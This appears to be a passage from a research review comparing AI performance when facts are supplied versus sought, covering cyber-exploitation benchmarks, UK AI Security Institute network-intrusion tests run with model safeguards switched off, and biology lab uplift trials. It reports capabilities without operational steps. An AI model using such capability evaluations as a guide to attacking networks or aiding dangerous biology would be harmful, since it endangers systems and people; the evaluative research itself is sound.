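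Still, the hints raised GPT-5.5's score by only about 17 of the 84 points it needed to reach a perfect score. Location was the most useful of the missing facts, but even with hints the agent failed on two thirds of the flaws. Some of these failures may also come from missing information, since an agent that knows which page has the flaw still has to work out which of the page's inputs is unsafe.

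The scoring rule probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Liu and colleagues gave credit only for flaws on their list, because they wanted to know exactly which flaw an agent had exploited. Agents without hints also found real flaws that weren't on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, but got no credit for them. An agent given the names of the pages therefore learned both where to look and which discoveries would count. CVE-Bench has the opposite rule, which favours an agent that searches freely.

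Liu and colleagues also tested how far agents could spread through simulated company networks after an initial break-in. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 31.7% of these tasks without hints. A map of the network helped several of the systems very little, but details of particular weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's score to 46.3%. Of the 156 machines, 113 were decoys, and the map did not show which ones. The map supplied many facts but few that could change the agent's next decision, so it had little value in the sense used in the first section.

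*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also tested agents at several hint levels. It gave eight agents the full source code of programs containing 40 flaws for which companies or open-source projects had paid rewards. An agent received no further information, the general type of weakness, the type plus the title of the original report, or the whole report. Unlike a short CVE description, a report includes steps for reproducing the flaw. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved in up to three attempts with no further information and with the whole report.

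| Agent | No information | Whole report | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 35.0 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 27.5 |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 52.5 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 62.5 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 37.5 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 35.0 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 55.0 |
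| Custom agent with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 37.5 |

Codex with o3 was the best at finding flaws but fourth at exploiting known ones. GPT-4.1 exploited more than half of the flaws it read about but found none. These rank reversals are weak because Codex's top score for finding flaws, 12.5%, came from just five flaws. Codex with o3 also refused to continue on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, which may have lowered its score when given the whole report.

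The differences also reflect more than acquisition gaps. Agents given the report also received the program that would check their work, so they knew exactly what counted as success. Agents without the report could succeed with any listed flaw in the target program, which made their task somewhat easier.

Knowing the type of weakness helped more in BountyBench than in AgentCyberRange. It nearly doubled the total rewards attached to the flaws that the eight agents found, from $9,700 to $18,705, though single rewards ranged from $10 to over $30,000, so a few valuable flaws could explain much of the increase. The two results are compatible because the agents in BountyBench had a large body of code and no idea where to look, so knowing the type narrowed the search. In AgentCyberRange, they already knew the page when they learned the type, and an agent can try several types of attack on one page.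 How much a hint helps depends on what the agent already knows, as with the hidden facts in Ask2Decide.

Zhang and colleagues point out that fewer than 1,000 types of weakness exist, so an agent with enough computing power could search for each type in turn. More searching can therefore replace some of the information in a hint. Repeating the whole search also helps. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the flaws in an average attempt but 28.2% in at least one of three attempts.

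Giving an agent more material to search helps less than telling it where to look. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 13 Android apps, first with only the scrambled version that users install and then with the source code as well. The success rate rose from 28.8% to 32.8%, or five more successes out of 125, which could be due to chance. The two Claude agents did not improve, but they refused to continue in 25% and 42% of their runs, which may have hidden a benefit.

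The source code seems to have a larger effect when distinct flaws are counted, since the agents detected 17 with it and 12 without it. This test avoids the problem of unlisted flaws by checking whether an attack broke one of the app's security rules, such as who may unlock a user's front door. An agent gets credit for breaking a rule even if nobody knew about the flaw it used.

### How fast the gap moved

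By 2026, models were finding many previously unknown flaws. The MobileCyBench paper reports that Mozilla credited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws in a single release of Firefox. In 2025, Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month.

Scores on a fixed set of tasks also rose quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, which tests whether a model can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy tasks, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any task in the top category, "elite".

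Even exploiting known flaws is not a solved problem. According to OpenAI figures relayed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have read about the older ones in training. If it had read about them, tests built on old flaws overstate how well a model uses a description it is given, and so overstate the gap between its performance when information is given and when it must be sought.

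The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where the model must find a way in and work through to a final goal without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

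| Network | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

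Zero Energy is the AI Security Institute's hardest network so far. Its builders gave it stronger security controls and did not plant a route for the attacker to find, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that they analysed likely threats and had the design reviewed for security. The models therefore had to find a way in that the builders did not know about, with no guarantee that one existed. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

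GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so a description of the network's weaknesses could not have raised its score. Twelve runs leave some room for luck, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed all twelve times about 5% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's acquisition gap on this network is therefore unlikely to exceed about 22 points. In 2024, GPT-4's gap was 80 points on much smaller targets. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the lack of a description is clearly no longer a general limit on what models can attack.

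Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways the test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, so they did not have to obtain everything themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same head start, the extra access was not enough on its own. The twelve runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on the one network tested, but its success rate on other well-defended networks could be lower.

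The lack of defenders probably matters more for finding unknown flaws than for exploiting known ones. An agent that knows the weak point can go straight to it, whereas one that has to search will try many things that fail, and each failure may alert somebody. In AgentCyberRange, agents repeatedly set off decoys meant to expose intruders and left warnings in the logs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which would have given a security team some time to notice it.

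## Biology test scores and novices in the laboratory

A model looking for an unknown software flaw can at least examine the program itself, but one advising someone in a laboratory usually depends on what that person tells it or shows it in photographs. If a beginner doesn't notice that a liquid has turned cloudy, or doesn't think it worth mentioning, the model has to give advice without that information.

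### What a biology question already contains

Models scored high on biology tests before anyone knew whether they could help a beginner in the laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Such questions are information-given tests. An expert writes each one, describing the problem in the correct technical terms and including the observations needed to solve it. In baking, for example, an expert's question about a failed loaf would mention that the dough never rose and that the yeast was two years old. A beginner who didn't know that old yeast loses its strength would probably say only that the bread came out heavy. A model that answers the expert's question perfectly may still give the beginner poor advice unless it asks about the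 yeast.

Test images can have the same problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026. It warns that tests built on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday lab work, where experiments fail and observations conflict.

Researchers measure uplift to find out whether high scores translate into practical help. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as web search. It measures people's performance, unlike the acquisition gap, which compares one model's performance with and without the facts. Uplift will be low if the model never learns what is going wrong, or if the novice gets perfect advice but spills the sample.

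### Eight weeks at the bench

The largest trial of this kind ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

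Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods, equipment and materials to use. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so blocked answers probably don't explain the results. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

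Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial, because together they represent the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless virus. The table combines the trial's main result with the rates for single tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
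| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, so the other group's lead means very little. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

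Among the single tasks, cell growing came closest to a statistically significant difference, with a p-value of 0.059. If models made no difference, chance alone would favour the model group at least this strongly in about 6% of trials. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the model group and 62.5% of the other group succeeded, and the p-value fell to 0.025. That result is less reliable than it looks, because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment and is one of several comparisons that Hong and colleagues made. The model group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average.

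Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, there is an 85.5% probability that access helped, and the average benefit was probably less than threefold.

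Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each of 21 steps. These 21 results overlap as evidence, since a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at the later steps. A calculation based only on the furthest step each person reached gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that models helped.

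### What participants got from the models

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so a general failure to use them does not explain the small effect. Individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, and people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. But people who are struggling may ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

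A photograph can show a model something that a novice doesn't know how to describe, but about 40% of the group never uploaded a picture, although that count leaves out uploads to Claude. The number of pictures a participant uploaded didn't predict success at growing cells either, though the same problem of interpretation applies.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what a healthy sample looks like or how to hold a tool, which is hard to convey in text. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

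The models could give participants step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, participants also needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, which the models often got wrong. The model group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to make a correct request.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked more closely at this task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They worked with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method of joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

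The original analysis made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, but it may have overstated the failure rate at that stage. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 asked for the right pieces and only 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21% among the 56. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that some then used them. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

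These figures give a rough estimate of what perfect advice could have achieved. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the group. That is twice the actual rate of 16% and well above the internet group's 18%. The estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even so, it implies that more than half of those who requested materials would have failed.

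### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more from similar models when the work was entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, again comparing AI models with ordinary internet access. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, switching between the two conditions. The other 47 had a technical background, and most did one task that could take up to 13 hours.

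Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5, compared with the pooled estimate of 1.4 in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives about 21 to 95, which is a probability of 18%.

The contrast is smaller in percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 12 points on the computer tasks, and the success rate at growing cells was about 14 points higher with models. Since 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, even a perfect assistant could have multiplied that rate by only 1.8. The harder laboratory tasks left plenty of room to improve, but the differences ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6.

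Novices with AI models often did better than experts who had the internet but no models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher than novices with models on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have scored higher with more time.

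Models working alone often did better still. They scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of the novices they assisted. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research knowledge, models alone scored 60.5% and assisted novices scored 42.2%. A novice could have matched a model on many of these questions by pasting them in and copying the answers.

Missing observations can't easily explain this loss, because the novices had the complete question and could pass it all on. Most of the assisted novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Some of the loss therefore came after a model had given a useful answer, as in the Oxford medical trial.

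The assisted novices scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But the novices also had web search, and a few found the exam's questions online, so their higher score may not be due to the conversation alone.

Only one of the eight sets showed no benefit from models. On Long-Form Virology, a long design problem, novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups received the paper the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of the benefit, because participants had to interpret the key source but didn't have to find it.

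If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding the relevant knowledge, and that value disappears when someone supplies the knowledge. But the researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for this problem, and some of the models refused to help. Given these faults, and with only one set of problems, the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

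### Why the laboratory effect was small

The two studies used models from the same period, so weaker models can't explain much of the difference. But the participants and tasks differed, so the smaller effect in the laboratory has several possible causes.

Two of them are acquisition problems. A novice may fail to notice the deciding observation or fail to mention it. The novice may also ask a question that is too vague, and the model may answer without asking for the missing details. Hong and colleagues think the novices' part in this is likely, since beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models performed much worse on poor prompts than 2026 models did, which suggests that the wording of the questions mattered.

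There is less evidence about what the models did. The published results count the participants' prompts but not the models' questions, so they don't show how often a model asked what the sample looked like or which materials the participant had already tried. In SymptomAI, the study of Fitbit users, chatbots that had to ask questions were more accurate than one that let the user lead. A similar instruction might have helped in the laboratory, but nobody tested one.

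A novice can fail for lack of manual skill even when the model has every relevant fact, so such failures are not an acquisition problem. Lack of skill must explain some of the failures in the trial, but two findings suggest it doesn't explain all of them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to be hard for people without hands-on training. The new analysis of the DNA task also traced many failures to work at the computer rather than at the bench.

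Wrong answers are harder to classify because the same bad recommendation could come from faulty reasoning or missing facts, and only the conversation before it would show which. The participants had the genetic sequences. A model that received all of them and still recommended the wrong pieces failed at reasoning, while a model that received only some lacked facts and should have asked for the rest.

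The trial had low statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore good evidence against the very large effect that Hong and colleagues expected, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

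The trial can't determine how much each cause contributed, because the final success rate combines them. Suppose a novice succeeds only if the model gets the facts about what is wrong, then gives the right advice, and the novice then carries it out. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 40%, the novice succeeds 16% of the time, which matches the model group's rate at assembling DNA. Chances of 50%, 80% and 40% also give 16%, although wrong advice is a bigger problem than missing facts in the first case and a smaller one in the second.

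Adding more groups could separate the causes. In one, an experienced biologist could watch each novice and give the model a complete report, while the novice still did all the manual work. Any improvement over novices who wrote their own reports would measure the effect of the facts missing from those reports. In another, a trained technician could carry out the advice novices obtained, which would measure the effect of manual skill. Hong and colleagues had only two groups, and because participants could choose which tasks to work on and when, even the differences between tasks are hard to interpret.

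### Evidence from newer models

No results from a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appear to be public. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a researcher on that study, recommends a new trial every six months, but more than a year has passed since the first one ended. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside them.

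Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. They expect newer models to produce more uplift, which is plausible for tasks like assembling DNA, where wrong advice was common. Better advice would help less when a novice carries out the lab work poorly or never mentions the observation that determines the right advice.

Current models still have difficulty deciding what to investigate next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LAB-Bench) has 20 tasks built from real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records that a laboratory had at the time and must choose the next step. The score is the share of about 20 yes-or-no criteria that the agent's choice meets. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided.

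GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5%, followed by Grok 4.7 with 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 with 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 18.4%. With only 20 tasks, the margin of error for the top two is seven or eight points either way. The scores may also be somewhat too low, since a laboratory's own decision isn't always the only good one.

Reilly and colleagues report that the agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist working with a model could often supply such a hint, but a novice usually could not.

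## Why the gap arises and what narrows it

The laboratory trial had no group in which the model received a complete report of what was going wrong, so laboratory biology has no information-given score. Every other kind of task has at least an approximate one. Each row of the table shows one model's scores in both settings. In the last column, "perhaps" marks a change in the order of the models that could be due to chance.

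| Case and model | Hidden facts | Who or what held them | Facts given | Had to find them | Rank reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in Hx2Dx Arena, GPT-6 Luna | Medical history, test results | Simulated patient, register of results | 83.9% | 47.4% | Yes |
| Everyday illness in the Oxford trial, GPT-4o | Symptoms | People acting as patients | 94.7% | 65.7% | Perhaps |
| Database queries in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | Three to five requirements | Simulated colleague | 90.7% | 39.3% | No |
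| Programming in HiL-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three to five requirements | Simulated colleague | 84.7% | 5.3% | Perhaps |
| Faults in running systems, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Which measurements matter | The system's records | 43.9% | 13.1% | Perhaps |
| Planning in Ask2Decide, GPT-6.1 Sol | Recent changes, unwritten rules | Simulated operator | 0.03 (loss) | 0.60 (loss) | Perhaps |
| Web research in DiscoBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Which meaning the user intended | Simulated user | 81.0% | 40.8% | Perhaps |
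| Car sale, two copies of Qwen3-235B | The other side's priorities | The other negotiator | 1.148 (joint score) | 1.096 (joint score) | Only one model |
| Software flaws in BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The flaw and how to exploit it | The program | 67.5% | 5.0% | Perhaps |

The sizes of these gaps are not comparable. Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost always fail without asking, which widens the gap, while a negotiator who knows nothing about the other side can still get a decent deal. The limits on questions also differ. The model playing the doctor had 50 turns, and the operator in the planning tasks sent at most 15 messages.

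Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the gap. Models may not notice that a fact is missing, may ask about the wrong things, may commit to an answer too early, or may have learned from training that asking questions is not rewarded.

### Failing to notice

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) hid the task itself from the models. They took 400 moments from the middle of simulated household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), replaced each task description with "xxxx" and left everything else unchanged. The prompt gave the models the option of asking the user a question. The table shows how often the models took an ordinary action instead.

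| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

Some of these actions were reasonable, since opening a cupboard can be a step in many chores. Others depended entirely on what the user wanted. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the goal, guessed that the user wanted a grey curtain because the model had just selected grey, and bought the curtain.

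That model had noticed the problem, and so had DeepSeek in most cases. In WebShop, DeepSeek wrote that the requirements were missing or unclear before 920 of its 960 actions, but acted anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the problem in fewer than 3% of its actions, but its visible reasoning was usually only a sentence or two, so it may have noticed the problem more often than that.

Older models also notice ambiguity more often than they ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but none asked for clarification in more than about 5% of its responses when prompted for an answer. The 60–80%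 figure overstates how well the models detect ambiguity, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous.

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on mathematics problems with either the goal or a necessary premise removed. The models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time, and about 50% when the prompt said they could. They asked for more information on at most 8% of complete problems, so they could often tell complete problems from incomplete ones. Permission alone doubled the rate, so failing to notice that information was missing can't fully explain why the models didn't ask. It may explain many of the cases where they had permission and still didn't ask.

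### Asking about the wrong things

Ravenda and colleagues provide the best evidence that poor questions lower scores. When every model diagnosed patients from GLM 5.3 Flash's interviews, the difference between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4. Most of the original difference therefore came from the interviews, although GLM's readings of the scans also helped the weaker models.

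Planning tasks show why choosing a question can be hard. When it had all the facts, GPT-6.1 Sol found the best plan in all 24 of the smaller tasks that Tang and colleagues set. When it had to ask for facts, its average loss was 0.18 on the easy tasks, 0.27 on the medium ones and 0.67 on the hard ones. In the easy tasks, the agent picks from six or seven ready-made plans, so it can check which facts would rule each one out. In the hard ones, it has to build a plan itself, and how much one fact matters depends on others it doesn't know. On the two largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 15 questions each and still got the worst possible loss on its first plan.

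A model can therefore be good at solving a problem but unable to work out which facts the solution depends on. Experiments in medicine support this explanation. The support in planning is less direct, because it comes from comparing which facts the models learned.

### Committing too early

Liu and colleagues also compared moments when the next step looked obvious with moments when the agent still had to make a choice. For example, if an agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, the obvious next step is to put the book there, even if the user wanted it on the desk. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without a readable task 99.7% of the time when there was an obvious next step and 28.9% of the time when there wasn't. The moments differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't prove that the obvious step caused the difference.

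Su and Cardie ran a more controlled test by giving models the same questions with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages made the answers more accurate but made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. A set of planning records may have a similar effect, which would explain why GLM 5.3 Flash questioned patients well but hardly questioned the operator.

When models have to seek information, much of the drop in their performance can come from stopping too early. GPT-5 on ambiguous web searches and Codex on programming tasks both did far better once researchers pushed them to ask more questions.

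But premature commitment doesn't explain the gap in diagnosis very well, because the failed conversations in Hx2Dx Arena were no shorter than the successful ones. A model that starts with a one-sentence referral can't easily give an answer without asking questions first, so the quality of those questions matters more. Premature commitment is more likely to be the main problem when the model has enough information to produce something that looks finished.

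### What training rewards

Models learn mostly from tasks that reward good answers. Ravenda and colleagues argue that medical exam questions, single-reply exercises and reinforcement learning on complete problems all reward the final answer and give no credit for asking questions. Su and Cardie similarly suggest that models do not express their uncertainty because human raters prefer direct answers. Both arguments are plausible, but neither team tested its argument by training a model.

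Liu and colleagues tested part of the idea. They trained seven small open-weights models to imitate recorded runs in which the task description was complete. As training continued, the models paid less attention to the description and more to their current surroundings. Attention is only a rough sign of what a model uses, so the team also swapped in a new task that made the recorded next action wrong. In most settings, models with more training still took the recorded action more often. One model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

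They suggest that imitation teaches this because a model can often predict the next recorded action from the surroundings without checking the task. Their results show that training on complete tasks can make a model less sensitive to what the user wants. The results don't show that this training makes a model ask fewer questions, or that the effect occurs in the much larger training runs of commercial models.

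Huang, Qin and colleagues trained models on both complete and incomplete mathematics problems and found a related conflict, in which training on long chains of reasoning could weaken a model's ability to ask for information. To test the whole explanation directly, researchers would train two copies of one model in the same way, except that one copy would also see incomplete prompts and earn rewards for useful questions. The training experiments below come close to this. They show that different rewards can improve asking, but those rewards could work without correcting the original cause of the gap.

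### Rewarding useful questions

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used professional writing tasks from 25 fields. They hid the recommended procedure and the required format, then let a model ask a simulated user up to five questions. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving it one point for each question whose answer drew on the hidden text. GPT-4o wrote the final document in every version of the experiment, so any improvement had to come from the questions.

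The share of requirements the documents met rose from 50% to 65% when Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions. Training the same model to imitate sample conversations lowered the share to 46%. Three human raters compared 30 pairs of questions and preferred the trained model's in 62% of judgments and o3-mini's in 20%.

However, some of the trained model's questions might not work with a real user. When the task was to plan maths lessons, it asked the user how to create a flexible framework that adapts to the pupils. The simulated user could answer by quoting the hidden procedure, but a real teacher might well have turned to the model for help with exactly that.

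### Training on medical cases

In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model to order tests. They converted 2,896 published case reports into simulated cases in which a model sees a test result only if it orders the test. Two stronger models worked through the cases, listing at each step the likely diseases, the main uncertainty and the tests that would reduce it. The team removed steps that led away from the right disease or changed the diagnosis for no reason related to the tests. They trained the small model on the remaining 32,681 examples.

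Its accuracy rose from 51% to 74% on an existing benchmark and from 46% to 69% on 300 cases of rare disease. It outscored one of its teacher models, the 235-billion-parameter Baichuan-M3 (69% and 66%), but not GPT-5.4 (81% and 82%). On the existing benchmark, it ordered 58% of the relevant tests, up from 36%. A clinician reviewed 100 of the rare disease cases without knowing which model had handled them, and judged 18% of the model's tests redundant, down from 49%.

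Hsu and colleagues first trained the model on tidy reconstructions of what the original doctors did, in which every test returned a useful result. This brought no improvement, because the model got stuck as soon as a test was unavailable or uninformative. Training on examples in which the stronger models ran into such problems worked much better.

In *Note2Chat*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to question patients. They turned hospital notes on 4,972 patients, covering ten conditions, into conversations. They trained the model first on these conversations, then on its own successful interviews, and finally on choosing between better and worse questions, where a better question uncovered a new relevant finding. Before each question, the model summarised the information it had and gave a reason for what it would ask next.

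| Model | Relevant findings obtained | Correct first diagnosis | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 15.7% | 38.8% | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 33.2% | 49.0% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on whole interviews | 55.4% | 62.0% | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained question by question | 46.2% | 70.0% | 17.3 |

The version trained on whole interviews collected more findings but made fewer correct diagnoses than the version trained question by question. This is another reason not to judge an interview by how many facts it uncovers.

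Neither medical study tested its models on complete cases before and after training, so the gains may reflect better diagnosis as well as better questions. This is a particular concern for Note2Chat because its training and test patients had the same ten conditions, so a model could have improved just by learning which diseases to expect.

### Choosing questions by information gain

A different approach leaves the model unchanged and uses a calculation to pick its questions. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, have a model list possible answers to the problem, discard those that contradict what it has already learned, and propose several questions. The system then estimates how much each question would reduce the uncertainty:

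expected information gain = uncertainty about the reply − average uncertainty about the reply if the answer were known

Suppose the model is trying to guess a famous person, and about half of its candidates are European. In the team's illustration, the reply to "Is this person European?" has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Knowing who the person was would reduce that uncertainty to 0.17 bits, so asking the question gains 0.80 bits of information about the person's identity. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits. The reply is almost as uncertain (0.89 bits), but knowing who the person was would hardly help to predict it (0.88 bits).

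In games of Twenty Questions, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 points over simply prompting the model to ask. The rate never fell, and it more than doubled in over half of the setups. Some of the gain probably comes from discarding candidates that contradict earlier replies, since even GPT-4o often suggested such candidates. The method also helped models learn people's taste in films, although a language model supplied the replies in both tasks.

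A question can have high information gain even when the value of the information is zero. In the first section's example of two diseases, asking about travel gains 0.97 bits even if one drug cures both and the answer would not change the prescription. The calculation has to target the decision, such as which drug to prescribe, or it will favour informative questions that don't help with that decision.

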